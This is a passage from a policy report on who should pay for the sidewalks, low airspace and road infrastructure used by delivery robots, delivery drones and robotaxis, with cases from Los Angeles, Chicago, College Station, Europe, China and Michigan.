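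In 2016, Los Angeles settled a lawsuit by people with disabilities by agreeing to spend about $1.4 billion on its sidewalks over 30 years, or roughly $47 million a year. The full repair backlog is probably larger, because that figure is a spending commitment rather than an estimate of all the repairs needed, and construction prices have risen since.

If Los Angeles had 1,000 robots, split evenly between two operators, the current permits would raise $40,000 a year, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the yearly repair commitment. A 25-cent trip fee would raise $750,000, or 1.6 percent, and West Hollywood's advertising payment would raise $1.46 million, or 3.1 percent. The city would need about 32,000 robots for the advertising payment to cover the whole commitment. These figures leave out the cost of running the program, which for scooters came to about $3 million.

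Fees on delivery robots therefore can't fund sidewalk repair in a large city at rates close to these. Raising the rates enough to do so would be unfair, because tree roots and decades of neglect did most of the damage before the robots arrived. A fee based on the costs the robots impose would fall far short of paying for the repair backlog.

The data that robots collect may be worth more than the fees. In 2025, Robot.com, the only operator in Washington, D.C., recorded about 35,000 data points on sidewalks there and in Arlington, Virginia, including dips and raised slabs. The District requires the company to share this information. Apart from the curb ramps in Venice, Next City found no case of a city using robot data to repair sidewalks. A city that accepts data in place of money should first decide who will read it and what budget will pay for the repairs.

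### Glendale

Two companies began running robots in Glendale, a city north of Los Angeles, before it had any rules for them. Butcher reports in *Delivery Robots Halted in the City* that the city council voted 3 to 2 in spring 2026 to have staff return with a proposed moratorium. The robots kept running, despite the article's title. According to CBS News' *Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom*, Ardy Kassakhian, who soon became mayor, wanted a pause until the city understood the robots' effects, while others on the council saw no problem.

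Staff then surveyed 38 businesses. The 13 restaurants that used the robots rated them 7.5 out of 10 for usefulness, but reported little effect on staffing or the number of orders. In July, staff recommended a one-year pilot in a limited area, with 25 robots for each operator.

The council voted 3 to 2 for a citywide pilot instead of a moratorium. Kassakhian voted no, objecting that the robots discourage people from going out to pick up a meal. Dan Brotman wanted the robots "regulated but not banned", and Elen Asatryan asked for speed limits. Alek Bartrosouf suggested charging the companies a share of their revenue on top of the city's costs, and wanted the robots to report problems through the city's app. Serve's vice president of policy had told LAist that the company already paid fees in Los Angeles, Chicago and West Hollywood and was open to similar arrangements elsewhere.

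The vote left the council to settle the details later, including any fee. The fee is unlikely to be the hardest part, since charging 25 cents for each of the 20,000 deliveries Serve had made since January 2025 would have brought Glendale only $5,000.

### Chicago

Chicago's council approved its delivery robot pilot in 2022, partly to learn how robots could fit in with existing sidewalk traffic (City of Chicago, 2022). Coco started in December 2024 and Serve in September 2025. By December 2025, resident Josh Robertson had started a petition to pause the program, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025).

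The campaign wants the city to release its findings on safety and disability access, hold a public hearing that also considers jobs, and set clear rules before the robots continue operating. By mid-February 2026 it had more than 3,600 signatures, according to its website, *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots*. The request for findings is reasonable, since gathering such information was a reason for the pilot.

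After a community meeting and a survey, 1st Ward alderman Daniel La Spata refused to let the companies expand beyond the parts of the ward they already served, according to Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026). A survey like this can overstate opposition, because people who dislike the robots are probably more likely to respond.

Mayor Brandon Johnson has defended the pilot as "serving its purpose" but acknowledged that some things need to improve. About 100 robots were operating across the city in March, and the program can't continue past May 2027 unless the council acts. In October 2026, two class-action lawsuits accused the companies of illegally collecting biometric information, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*. Cities that ask operators for sidewalk data should make sure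 it doesn't include images of people.

A higher fee would do little to satisfy the petitioners in Chicago, who are asking for evidence and rules. It would also do little to address the objections in Vancouver, Canada, where a new council took office after an election. A motion for the council's November 18 committee meeting proposed ending work on the city's robot pilot, citing the "privatization of public spaces", barriers to access and the effect on local jobs (Maloney, 2026, *Restoring Vancouver’s Leadership as an Inclusive, Compassionate and Resilient City*). An operator could pay the city for the space it uses, but that wouldn't clear a blocked ramp or replace a courier's lost income.

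Cities often compromise by capping the number of robots, which limits the harm while they gain experience. Boston's terms allow no more than 12 robots at the start, according to the city's *Sidewalk delivery robots*. Pasadena's proposed pilot would allow three operators with 20 robots each. A citywide cap can still leave too many robots on one narrow street, so it works best alongside a rule on sidewalk width.

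### What state law allows

Washington and Texas show how much a city's options depend on its state. Washington law requires robot operators to follow the rules of the local government that controls the right-of-way. Kirkland relies on that law for its yearly fee, its width rule and its power to revoke a permit.

A 2019 Texas law lets robots use sidewalks at up to 10 miles an hour. Cities may add their own rules only if these are consistent with the state's. A Texas city could probably keep robots off a few crowded blocks, but a citywide ban would contradict the state's permission. An operator might argue that a high yearly fee also contradicts it, so a fee limited to the cost of inspections would be legally safer.

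California has mostly left regulation of delivery robots to its cities, so neighboring cities around Los Angeles have very different rules. Their fees may still be open to legal challenge. The state bans charging for the use of streets, which is also an obstacle to a robotaxi mileage charge. That ban covers highways too, and the vehicle code defines a sidewalk as part of a highway. A city could respond that it is charging rent for public property or recovering the cost of a permit. A dispute is less likely if the operator voluntarily signs an agreement, like the ones West Hollywood uses.

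Florida bars cities from regulating robotaxis but lets cities and counties adopt rules for the safe operation of delivery robots. *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that the county is considering speed limits and restrictions on idling and on where the robots can go. Florida's law on the robots mentions safety rules but not fees, so the county has clearer authority to limit their speed than to charge for their use of the sidewalk.

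## Paying for drone traffic management and low airspace

Delivery drones use shared airspace instead of streets and sidewalks. They depend on federal rules and fly over people who haven't ordered anything. The table shows who provides what drones need in the United States and who pays for it.

| What a drone needs | Who provides it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, approvals and inspections | FAA | Mostly airline passengers and taxpayers |
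| Separation from other drones | Operators and private service companies | Operators |
| Radio links | Mobile carriers, or open frequencies | Operators pay carriers, while open frequencies are free |
| Launch sites | Stores and other landowners, under local zoning | Operators and stores |
| Tolerance of noise | People under the route | The same people, who receive nothing for it |

Radio spectrum is the closest thing to a market in public airspace. Mobile carriers bid about $81 billion for one set of frequencies in a federal auction that ended in 2021, so an operator that controls its drones over a mobile network pays a little toward that sum through its data plan. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules for a band reserved for drone control.

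### Traffic control without controllers

Air traffic controllers keep airliners apart by talking to their pilots. That would not work for thousands of small drones with nobody aboard, so NASA began designing a digital system in 2013. Before each flight, the operator's software reserves a block of airspace around the route for a set time and shares the reservation with other operators' software. If two reservations overlap, the operator that planned later has to change its route or wait. In 2024, federal regulators approved Wing and Zipline to share airspace over the Dallas suburbs this way.

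Reserving airspace is free, so an operator loses nothing by booking more space or time than it needs. This does no harm while the sky is mostly empty, but it would delay competitors above a busy shopping center. A small charge for the space and time reserved would discourage excess booking.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules for drones flying beyond their operator's sight in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025). Part 108 would cover these flights at or below 400 feet. Part 146 would create a way to certify companies that provide traffic services, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). An operator could buy these services or provide its own, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*.

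This arrangement keeps most of the cost of traffic management out of public budgets, but it could hurt small operators. A large delivery company that sold traffic services to a smaller rival would see where the rival flew and could charge it a high price. The FAA proposes to vet services against technical standards, which would not necessarily prevent either problem.

As of December 3, 2026, the White House had been reviewing the final rules since July 10, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The legal deadline is December 7, but the FAA could miss it, since it published the proposal almost a year late. Until the rules take effect, operators need a waiver or an exemption to fly drones beyond their own sight, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

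The proposed Part 108 rule would also impose a cost on some pilots. Drones now have to give way to all other aircraft, but under the proposal, an aircraft that did not broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to the drone. Gliders, crop dusters and some helicopters do not have to broadcast outside certain airspace, so their pilots would have to buy equipment or keep out of the way of drones they can barely see. The FAA reopened public comment on this point in January 2026.

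### What drones pay the FAA

The main charge that delivery drone operators pay the FAA is a $5 registration fee, which covers a small commercial drone for three years. If the drone made ten deliveries a day, the fee would come to about a twentieth of a cent per delivery.

Drone registration fees raised about $1.4 million a year from 2016 through 2018, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019). In fiscal 2018 the FAA committed at least $69.7 million to work on drones, about 50 times as much. The cost was probably higher, because many employees worked on both drones and ordinary aircraft and did not consistently record how they divided their time. The service that handles requests to fly drones in controlled airspace near airports was expected to cost the FAA $62 million from 2019 through 2023, even though private companies process the requests at their own expense.

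Passengers and other users of ordinary aircraft covered most of this through the taxes described earlier. GAO found wide agreement in both industries that drone companies should bear the cost of drones. The FAA's Drone Advisory Committee had already concluded that the industry might have to pay a future user fee to cover the cost of running a traffic management system.

The FAA can't introduce a drone fee on its own, because Congress has barred it since fiscal 1998 from creating new aviation user fees without specific permission. Congress gave that permission for rockets in 2025, and Daleo reports that the FAA is preparing to charge for every launch and reentry it authorizes. For drones, the FAA still has to work out what to charge for. GAO reported in December 2025 that the FAA expected to finish a study around mid-2026 of how its costs divide among users.

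Companies dispute whether a fee should cover the cost of writing the rules. Some told GAO that rulemaking and enforcement are core government work that general taxes should fund. GAO noted that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and several financial regulators already charge the industries they oversee. Drone rules also protect airline passengers and people on the ground, which is an argument for splitting the cost between the industry and taxpayers.

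When to start charging drone operators matters more than the principle of charging them. If 5 million flights a year had to cover $69.7 million, the charge would be about $14 per flight, and few customers would order a sandwich by drone. With 500 million flights, it would be 14 cents. Average-cost fares create the same problem for a new robotaxi service. Congress could let taxpayers cover the start-up costs and begin charging once the number of flights reached a set level, but it would have to write that level into law before the industry was large enough to resist.

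GAO lists several ways to set a fee, including per flight, by distance in controlled airspace or by the value of the cargo. It says policymakers could exempt police drones and might drop some fees if people would skip a safety requirement to avoid paying them. Charging by cargo value seems especially awkward for deliveries, because a drone carrying a $900 phone takes up no more airspace than one carrying a meal, and someone would have to check what was in the box.

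### Europe's search for a paying customer

The European Union also relies on companies to sell traffic services, but divides the work differently. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021), each member state decides where to establish "U-space airspace". Drone operators there must use a certified service provider or become one. Providers authorize flights and warn of nearby traffic, using common information such as maps of closed areas and notices of temporary restrictions.

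Egis' *U-space implementation in Europe* explains that traffic services are meant to be competitive, but a government may give one provider the exclusive right to supply the common information. A single source is safer because two companies working from different maps might send drones into the same space. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), adds that the common information provider can't also be a traffic service provider. Otherwise it could favor its own service over its competitors'.

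Spain has chosen ENAIRE, its state-owned air navigation company, as the sole source of common information. ENAIRE (2026) also says its digital platform will allow it to become certified as a traffic service provider. Doing both appears to conflict with EASA's rule, unless Spain separates the two roles.

The harder problem is finding enough flights to pay for either service. A traffic service provider must show that its prices will cover its costs before it can be certified. But in *What's missing from EASA's first U-space Easy Access Rules?*, written before any member state had certified a provider, Butterworth-Hayes found no clear source of income. He asked whether operators would accept €5, €10 or €15 a flight. ENAIRE coordinated 7,570 drone operations in Spain in 2025. At €10 each, they would have raised €75,700, about enough to pay one engineer.

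Demand is weak elsewhere too. EASA surveyed 11 member states and found 496 active authorizations for flights beyond the operator's sight, according to the trade site Unmanned Airspace. The states reported only 89 of them as economically viable, mostly in Germany and Norway.

Lithuania has set a 2026 price for common information of €84.59 per cubic kilometer of U-space airspace, according to Oro Navigacija's *Common Information Services* (2026). The notice does not specify whether service providers or drone operators pay. A zone covering 100 square kilometers up to a height of 120 meters contains 12 cubic kilometers, so its fee would be about €1,015. Charging by volume gives the common information provider predictable revenue, because the fee does not depend on the number of flights. For the same reason, it puts the risk of weak demand on whoever pays and does not discourage flights at busy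 times.

Some operators object to paying for airspace that used to be free. Butterworth-Hayes recounts that when Norway's airport company planned to charge for drone flights near airports, the drone expert Jonas Stjernberg accepted charges for services that made flying safer but not for access alone. That distinction is reasonable until the airspace becomes so crowded that giving one drone access delays others.

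### China's network and its concessions

Chinese governments have built drone infrastructure ahead of demand. The national government named the "low-altitude economy", which includes delivery drones and air taxis, as a growth industry in its 2024 work report. Cities then began paying for landing sites, communications and traffic software, often through companies they own. Shenzhen set out to build more than a thousand landing sites and has subsidized new delivery routes. Operators there therefore start with a network and a subsidy, while American operators have to finance their own sites.

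A city that builds first has to recover the money. In late 2024 Pingyin, a county in Shandong province, announced that a local company, Shandong Jinyu General Aviation, had won a 30-year concession to run the county's low-altitude economy with a bid of 924 million yuan, or about $130 million. The national government and the military control the airspace, so the county could not sell it. A local concession can cover only the business on the ground and related services, such as landing sites, tours and deliveries.

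The company would need a great deal of traffic to recover the price. Spread over 30 years, without interest, the price comes to 30.8 million yuan a year. If the company earned 3 yuan from each flight, it would need about 28,000 flights a day, in a county of a few hundred thousand people. Tours and other work would earn more per flight than deliveries, but the company still seems to have bet on an industry that barely existed there.

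A long concession gives a local government cash at once and passes the risk to the buyer, but only if the buyer is independent. If the same government owns the buyer, or the buyer borrows from state banks against revenue that never arrives, the public still bears the loss. The county also gives up control over prices for a generation, before anyone knows what a flight will be worth. A five-year contract with a share of revenue would bring in less at first, but it would let the county change the terms if its estimate proved wrong.

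### What states and cities control

American states and cities have far less control over low airspace than Shenzhen does. Federal law gives the national government sovereignty over the airspace, and the FAA applies its rules "from the ground up", in the words of GAO. In 1973 the Supreme Court struck down a night curfew on jets in Burbank, California, because federal control of aircraft noise preempted it. In 2017 a federal court used similar reasoning to strike down a ban in Newton, Massachusetts, on drone flights below 400 feet over private property without the owner's permission. The court found that the rule amounted to a ban on most drone flights.

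Cities control land use, so they can decide through zoning whether a store may put a launch site in its parking lot, how far the site must be from houses, and whether it needs a wall. They can also refuse takeoffs and landings in their own parks, or rent out a public roof or lot for them. Cities can regulate what happens on the ground but not a drone's path through the air, so a launch-site permit that dictated routes would probably exceed their authority. States can punish people who use drones to spy or harass.

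State law can limit cities further. Texas bars its cities from regulating drone operations, with a few exceptions such as special events. That leaves a Texas city mainly with zoning, which it has to use before a drone site opens.

Landowners have some rights to low airspace under a 1946 Supreme Court ruling for Causby, a North Carolina chicken farmer whose birds panicked and died as military planes passed 83 feet above the farm. The court held that landowners own at least as much of the space above the ground as they can use, and that flights so low and frequent could amount to taking the property, but it set no exact height. Homeowners would have a much weaker case against a quiet drone at 200 feet than Causby had against a bomber at 83 feet, so few could expect to win damages.

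### Can a city tax a drone delivery?

Section 40116 of the federal transportation code bars states and cities from taxing the sale of air transportation or the gross receipts from it. Congress wrote this ban in the 1970s, after airports and cities had begun to tax airline passengers. Read literally, it would stop a city from taxing drone services the way San Francisco taxes robotaxi fares.

It is less clear whether the ban applies to a drone that carries a sandwich two miles within one city. "Air transportation" in this law mainly means carriage between states or countries. But a package may be on the last leg of a journey from another state, and Wing sought federal authority for interstate air transportation before it began deliveries in 2019. If a city taxed delivery fees, an operator would probably argue that its deliveries were part of interstate transportation. It could also cite a separate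 1978 law that bars states and cities from enforcing laws related to an air carrier's prices, routes or services.

The same section allows states to collect property taxes, net income taxes, and sales taxes on goods and services. A city-owned airport may charge reasonable landing fees. A state or city may tax a commercial flight only if the aircraft takes off or lands there, so a suburb can't tax drones that only fly over it, even if residents hear them.

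The safest tax is one that treats all deliveries alike. Colorado charges a fee of a little under 30 cents on retail deliveries made by motor vehicle, so drone deliveries are exempt. The state could remove the words "by motor vehicle" and attach the fee to the sale of the goods. This would raise money and stop favoring drones over vans, but the fee would be the same for a noisy flight over 400 bedrooms as for a quiet one over a parking lot.

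### Leasing the air above roads

Brent Skorup, a legal scholar who worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, has proposed that states lease or auction drone corridors above public roads. States and cities own the land under most roads, so by the reasoning in the Causby case they also have some claim to the air just above it. An auction would give each corridor to the operator that valued it most, much as federal auctions do with radio frequencies, and the public would receive the money.

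Corridors above roads would also keep drones away from back yards and put their noise where traffic is already loud. If courts ever gave landowners stronger rights over low flights, the corridors would spare operators from negotiating with thousands of homeowners.

The main legal objection to leasing airspace is that a lease is worthless if the state can't exclude anyone, and the FAA maintains that it alone decides who may fly. Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced a bill in 2019 and again in 2021 that would have given states and landowners more control over the first 200 feet, but it did not pass. Even if it had, operators could have avoided many of the charges by flying between 200 and 400 feet.

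There are also practical objections. Roads are seldom the shortest route. On a street grid, a customer 3 miles east and 4 miles north is 5 miles away in a straight line and 7 by road, so a drone following the roads would fly 40 percent farther and drain its battery sooner. A drone that failed over a highway could fall in front of a car. An exclusive lease would also give one company a local monopoly, and the highest bid would reflect the profit from that monopoly as well as the value of the space.

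A state could avoid the monopoly by opening each corridor to every operator and charging a toll. But a toll on road corridors would push drones back over houses if flying there stayed free. A low charge above highways and a higher one above homes would be better for neighbors.

### College Station

Amazon began drone deliveries in College Station, Texas, in December 2022. In 2024 it asked the FAA to let it increase its flights there from 200 a day to 469. Residents near the launch site complained, and some compared the sound of the drones to a chainsaw. The mayor, John Nichols, wrote to the FAA to oppose the increase. Amazon then told the city it would look for another site and let its lease run out. It ended deliveries in College Station in 2025.

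The city's test found that the drones made between 47 and 61 decibels, roughly the range from a quiet room to a conversation. A chainsaw is far louder, so the comparison exaggerates the volume. The residents still had reasonable complaints about how often they heard the drones and what kind of sound they made. In a 2017 NASA experiment, 38 people listened to recordings of drones and road vehicles and rated how annoying each one was. They found the drones about as annoying as road vehicles that were 5 or 6 decibels louder.

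The FAA's usual measure of noise would hardly register any of this. It averages sound over a full day, adding 10 decibels to anything between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. The agency has long treated noise near homes as significant once that average reaches 65 decibels. If drones passed a house 100 times a day, at 61 decibels for 30 seconds each time, their daily average would be about 46 decibels. Even a drone hovering nearby at 61 decibels continuously from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. would average only 59.

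That threshold comes from work on airports, where a few very loud jets dominate the average. For drones, officials would learn more by counting how many times a day each house can hear one above the background noise, which is also easier for residents to check.

College Station got the result its mayor wanted without any power to order it. Pressure worked because Amazon had one site, a lease about to end and a reason to care about its reputation. Other towns may not have those advantages. Ending the service also stopped the noise for neighbors at the expense of customers who liked the deliveries. A charge for noise might have led Amazon to move the launch site or change its routes instead.

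### What a charge per flight should reflect

A flat charge for each flight would encourage operators to carry more per trip, but it would give them no reason to avoid houses. To reflect the cost to neighbors, the charge has to depend on who hears the drone and when. A simple version is

charge = homes that hear the flight × cost per home × weight for the hour

If a typical household would want $3 a month to put up with 20 drone passes a day, or 600 a month, that comes to half a cent per pass. If people can clearly hear a drone within 200 feet on either side of its route, a two-mile flight is audible across about 97 acres. At four homes an acre, that area includes 388 homes. A three-mile route along a highway lined with stores might affect only ten. The FAA adds 10 decibels to noise at night, which makes one night flight count as much as ten by day, so this example gives flights after 10 p.m.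 a weight of 10.

| One-way route | Homes | Daytime charge | Charge after 10 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 miles over houses | 388 | $1.94 | $19.40 |
| 3 miles along a highway | 10 | $0.05 | $0.50 |

An operator would fly the extra mile to save $1.89. Almost nobody would order a late-night delivery over houses at that price, so in practice the charge would work as a curfew on everything except urgent deliveries such as medicine.

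Noise also depends on height. Doubling a drone's height cuts the sound directly below it by about 6 decibels, although the sound may then reach more homes faintly. Height matters most during deliveries. Zipline's newer drone stays about 300 feet up and lowers the package on a line, while other designs come down close to the yard. A charge based on time spent near the ground would favor Zipline's design, and next-door neighbors would benefit most.

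The formula treats 20 passes over one house as equal to one pass over each of 20 houses. Many people would tolerate one drone a day but resent 20. People who live beside a launch site hear every drone leave and return, so an operator may owe them more than the formula suggests. It could pay them directly, since it knows who they are, or put the site behind a warehouse, away from homes.

Operators would already have most of the data needed to charge for flights. Under the proposed Part 108, they would record each flight's path, height, date, time and landing place, according to the FAA. They would regularly report only totals such as flight hours to the agency, so the government would need a right to see or audit the detailed records to impose any charge. Those records also show which households ordered what and when, but the government should need only the route, height and hour.

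A city could not easily impose this charge itself. A price that varied by route and height would influence where drones fly, and federal law reserves that decision for the FAA. Congress could authorize a federal charge and return the money to the places under the routes, including suburbs where no drone lands. It would first need a better figure than the assumed $3 a month. Researchers could get one by comparing house prices and complaints near new launch sites, before and after they open, with those in similar neighborhoods farther away. Walmart's 300 new Zipline sites would be a good place to start, if someone records the noise levels there before flights begin.

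## Deciding who pays for infrastructure built for autonomous vehicles

The charges described so far are for streets and airspace that already exist. Some governments also alter streets to suit driverless cars. They put cameras and radar on poles, connect traffic signals to cars, repaint lane markings, publish road closures as data and plan reserved lanes. Depots also need new power lines. Other people may benefit from this infrastructure, so it is harder to decide what share of the cost an operator should pay.

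### China's connected roads

In July 2024 China chose 20 cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, to test what it calls vehicle-road-cloud integration (Yicai's *China rolls out vehicle road cloud integration trials across 20 cities*). Cameras and radar at an intersection track everything that moves. A roadside computer combines their readings and sends them to passing cars and a central platform. A car can then receive a warning that a cyclist is about to come out from behind a truck, or that the light will turn red in eight seconds.

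An intersection equipped for autonomous vehicles needs four to eight cameras, four radar units and a laser scanner, according to Bork (*China*). Liu, Qin and Ding (*In Depth*, 2024) put the cost of the hardware at up to 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000, and the total with software and maintenance at more than 1 million yuan.

Beijing is still building infrastructure for autonomous vehicles. Over three weeks in June and July 2026, it announced tenders worth about 4.59 billion yuan ($650 million) across 16 areas, according to 东方财富网's *北京投46亿布局16区域 “车路云一体化”迎“全链路”利好* (2026). One tender covers 1,512 intersections in five outer districts for 835 million yuan, or about 552,000 yuan per intersection.

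Governments pay for most infrastructure built for autonomous vehicles. Changchun, a carmaking city in northeastern China, planned to invest 12.7 billion yuan over three years (Liu and Peng, 2024, *Changchun invests big in traffic infra*). Liu, Qin and Ding cite an industry estimate that central and local governments could invest more than 600 billion yuan by the end of 2024. That estimate is probably far too high, because it would average more than 30 billion yuan per pilot city, over twice Changchun's three-year plan.

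Few cars use the equipment. By July 2026 the 20 cities had more than 60,000 devices serving more than 100,000 vehicles, or roughly 1.7 vehicles per device, according to 郭's *工信部：深入推进“车路云一体化”生产准入和通行试点* (2026). TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) estimates that only about 4 percent of vehicles in 2025 had the technology to communicate with roadside units.

Carmakers have since become more interested. By October 2026, 22 Chinese and foreign companies had joined the effort, and they aim to connect roadside data to their cars' driving systems in 2027, according to *“车路云一体化”产业链初成 比亚迪、小米、丰田等22家车企入局* (张, 2026).

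Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who run the projects. In *2025车路云一体化年终总结* (拾元, 2025), ten insiders reviewed the program's progress. Liu Jinjing, a director of a Shenzhen company, said cities were building blindly and leaving equipment idle. Wu Junxian, manager of a Shanghai data company, said a medium-sized pilot costs tens of millions of yuan a year to maintain, while carmakers are reluctant to subscribe. Yao Danya of Tsinghua University said the roadside data was not accurate or stable enough to control a car directly. Most of these people would gain from more spending, which makes their complaints more believable. A chip company employee also told Liu, Qin and Ding that some projects switched their systems on only for official inspections, but one anonymous source can't show how common that is.

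Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, has had better results. It connected more than 4,000 traffic signals, and the chairman of a company in the industry says the city's roads now carry 17 percent more traffic at peak times. If that is right, drivers of ordinary cars benefit too, and the signals could be worth public money even if no robotaxi used them.

### Michigan's planned lane

In 2020 Michigan's transportation department (MDOT) chose the company Cavnue to develop a lane for connected and automated vehicles along about 39 miles of Interstate 94 between Ann Arbor and Detroit. Cavnue raised $130 million from private investors, according to Land Line's *Michigan moves forward with plans for 25-mile automated vehicle corridor on I-94*. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Cavnue paid for the design, permits and construction of a three-mile pilot. MDOT's *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor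 Project* says the state has contributed only staff time and expects private money to pay for construction of the full lane too.

The pilot opened in spring 2024 and was due to end in December 2025, according to MDOT's *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Corridor Project*. The Federal Permitting Dashboard lists the federal environmental review as finished in April 2025. As of November 2026, MDOT described the first long segment, about 26 miles, as still being planned.

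Cavnue has meanwhile found work with other states. Consor Engineers' *Cavnue Awarded Contract to Deliver Next Generation Traffic Operations Data Service* (2026) announced a contract to monitor Interstate 95 around Richmond, Virginia. LaFontaine's *Looking back on a month of progress in May* (2026) reports that Texas opened a four-mile stretch of highway with Cavnue's sensors in May 2026. In both states the sensors help traffic managers find crashes and hazards faster, whatever kind of car is involved, so the states have a reason to buy the equipment before driverless cars need it.

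If the technology fails, Chinese governments lose the money they spent on it. In Michigan, Cavnue's investors have taken that risk so far, while the public would provide the lane.

### Should cities adapt their streets?

NACTO, the association of city transportation officials, says operators must handle streets "as they exist today" and cities have no duty to rebuild them. It points out that every city has a backlog of repairs and often changes its traffic plans for construction and events. A city that promised perfect lane markings might be unable to keep that promise once snowplows scraped the paint. Roadside equipment can also fail when cars need it most. In a power outage like San Francisco's, sensors without backup batteries would stop working along with the traffic lights.

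Supporters of shared equipment reply that a sensor on a pole can see around corners, which even the best sensors on a car can't do. China Daily quotes one supporter who argues that connected roads also ease the growing demand for computing power inside the car. One set of equipment can serve every car that passes, so the cost per car falls as more cars use it.

Whether sharing is cheaper depends on how much equipment each car can then do without:

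cars needed to break even = cost of the roadside equipment / saving per car

If the equipment in Beijing's five outer districts let carmakers leave out 5,000 yuan of sensors and computing per car, about 167,000 cars would have to use it to cover the 835 million yuan, before any maintenance. But a carmaker can't leave out those parts if the car also has to drive on roads without the equipment, so the saving per car is close to zero until coverage is nearly complete.

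Waymo already runs thousands of robotaxis on ordinary streets, so cities don't need to install roadside sensors to get robotaxi service. A better reason to install them is that they could prevent crashes or smooth traffic, which a city can test at a few intersections before equipping a thousand.

Who pays also affects how much infrastructure an operator asks for. *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (Li and Zardini, 2026) uses a model based on Manhattan in which robotaxis can drive only on equipped streets, and the operator chooses which streets to equip within a budget. If it equips fewer streets, its cars may have to take longer routes and spend more time on each trip. Suppose equipping one more block would cost $60,000 a year and save the fleet $30,000 worth of driving time. The operator would leave that block out if it were spending its own money, but would ask for it if the city were paying.

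### Four questions for dividing the bill

The city should start by asking who benefits besides the companies running the vehicles. Taxpayers can reasonably pay for connected signals if they shorten everyone's trip, but if only one company's cars can read a signal's messages, that company should pay for the messages.

The city should also ask whether it would have built the same thing anyway. If so, the operator owes at most the extra cost of adapting it. Suppose a city was going to repaint a street's lane lines for $4,000 a mile, and an operator wants wider lines that would cost $6,000 a mile. The operator's share is no more than $2,000 a mile, and less if the wider lines also help people see the road at night.

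How a city can collect money for infrastructure depends on whether it can keep operators who don't pay from using it. It can require payment to enter a lane, but it can't stop a car's cameras from reading painted road markings, so it would have to fund the markings by charging every operator or using taxes.

The last question is who bears the loss if the technology changes. In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission reserved a band of radio frequencies for communication between cars and roadside equipment, and states installed radios to use it. In 2020 the commission gave more than half of the band to Wi-Fi and similar uses and chose a different radio standard for the rest. States that had bought the older radios had to plan to replace them or switch them off.

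A city can make whoever asks for specialized equipment bear the risk that it will be abandoned before it is paid off. If an operator is paying for $1 million of sensors evenly over their expected ten-year life and leaves after three years, $700,000 remains unpaid. The city could collect the full amount at the start or require a bond that covers the balance.

### Road-closure data

NACTO warns that robotaxis interpret road closures differently from people. It suggests telling anyone with a permit to close a lane how to mark the closure so that the cars recognize it. Cities can also send operators their curb rules, a list of work zones and automatic stay-away areas around emergencies, using the same data standards that operators can use to report to cities.

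Robotaxi operators need to know which streets are closed, but so do many others, including bus drivers, ambulance crews and the companies that make navigation apps. A well-run city would collect most of this information anyway. Suppose a data feed of street closures costs $300,000 a year, of which $60,000 pays for faster updates that only robotaxis need. If operators run 1,200 cars in total, they would owe $50 a car. The other $240,000 could come from taxes or from the contractors and event organizers who close the streets. If the contractors and organizers paid all of it and took out 10,000 permits a year, each permit would cost $24 more.

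The city shouldn't cut off an operator that doesn't pay, though it technically could, because the operator's cars might then drive into a work crew. It would be safer to include the $50 in a fee that every operator owes. The city also has little to lose if the technology changes, since a list of closed streets is useful to any kind of car.

Even a good feed won't include a water main that burst five minutes ago. Operators still need cars that can recognize a closure on their own, and a missing entry shouldn't automatically excuse an operator whose car drives past a barrier.

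### A dedicated lane

The Michigan lane would replace an existing lane that anyone can use. At first all cars could still use it, but MDOT may reserve it for connected and automated vehicles once enough of them are on the road. State senator Jeff Irwin voted against the law that allows this. Current, an Ann Arbor magazine, reported that he objected to taking an expensive public resource and "cordoning it off for private and not public use."

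Suppose 5,400 cars an hour use three lanes, each of which can carry about 2,000. If the state reserves one lane and 10 percent of the cars qualify to use it, 540 cars use that lane and the other 4,860 must share two lanes that can carry 4,000. By the end of the hour, 860 cars are waiting, and the average driver in those two lanes loses about six and a half minutes. If drivers' time is worth $20 an hour, the delay costs them about $10,400, or $19 for each car in the reserved lane. At least 1,400 cars, or 26 percent of the traffic, would have to use the reserved lane to prevent a queue.

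MDOT is considering a toll on the lane, but charging one would need federal approval. The agency says the money would go toward building, operating and maintaining the lane. *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor* adds that the toll could help make up for falling gas tax revenue. Neither use addresses the delay in the other lanes.

The answers to the four questions support charging the users of a reserved lane for nearly all of it. The state wouldn't build it for ordinary traffic, most of the benefit goes to the cars allowed in, and electronic tolls make it easy to charge them. The state could reasonably pay for the cameras that detect crashes, since it would want those anyway. MDOT also plans to let buses use the lane for free, which makes sense because one bus can carry as many people as dozens of cars. The case for letting empty robotaxis use the lane is much weaker, since families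 in older cars can't use it.

MDOT says that Cavnue will keep the technology up to date. The state should put that promise in a contract, because companies can be sold or fail. Cavnue was a subsidiary of Sidewalk Infrastructure Partners in 2024, according to Axios' *First look* (2024), and Consor Engineers now owns it. The contract should let the state reopen the lane to everyone without compensating the company, and require a bond to pay for removing the equipment.

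### Power for charging depots

A depot's power supply mostly benefits one operator, and the size of the connection depends on how that operator charges its cars. Suppose a depot houses 200 robotaxis that each drive 128 miles a day, Waymo's average in California, and use 0.45 kilowatt-hours a mile. Charging them evenly over the day would draw about 480 kilowatts. Running 40 fast chargers at the same time, at 100 kilowatts each, would draw 4,000 kilowatts, more than eight times as much.

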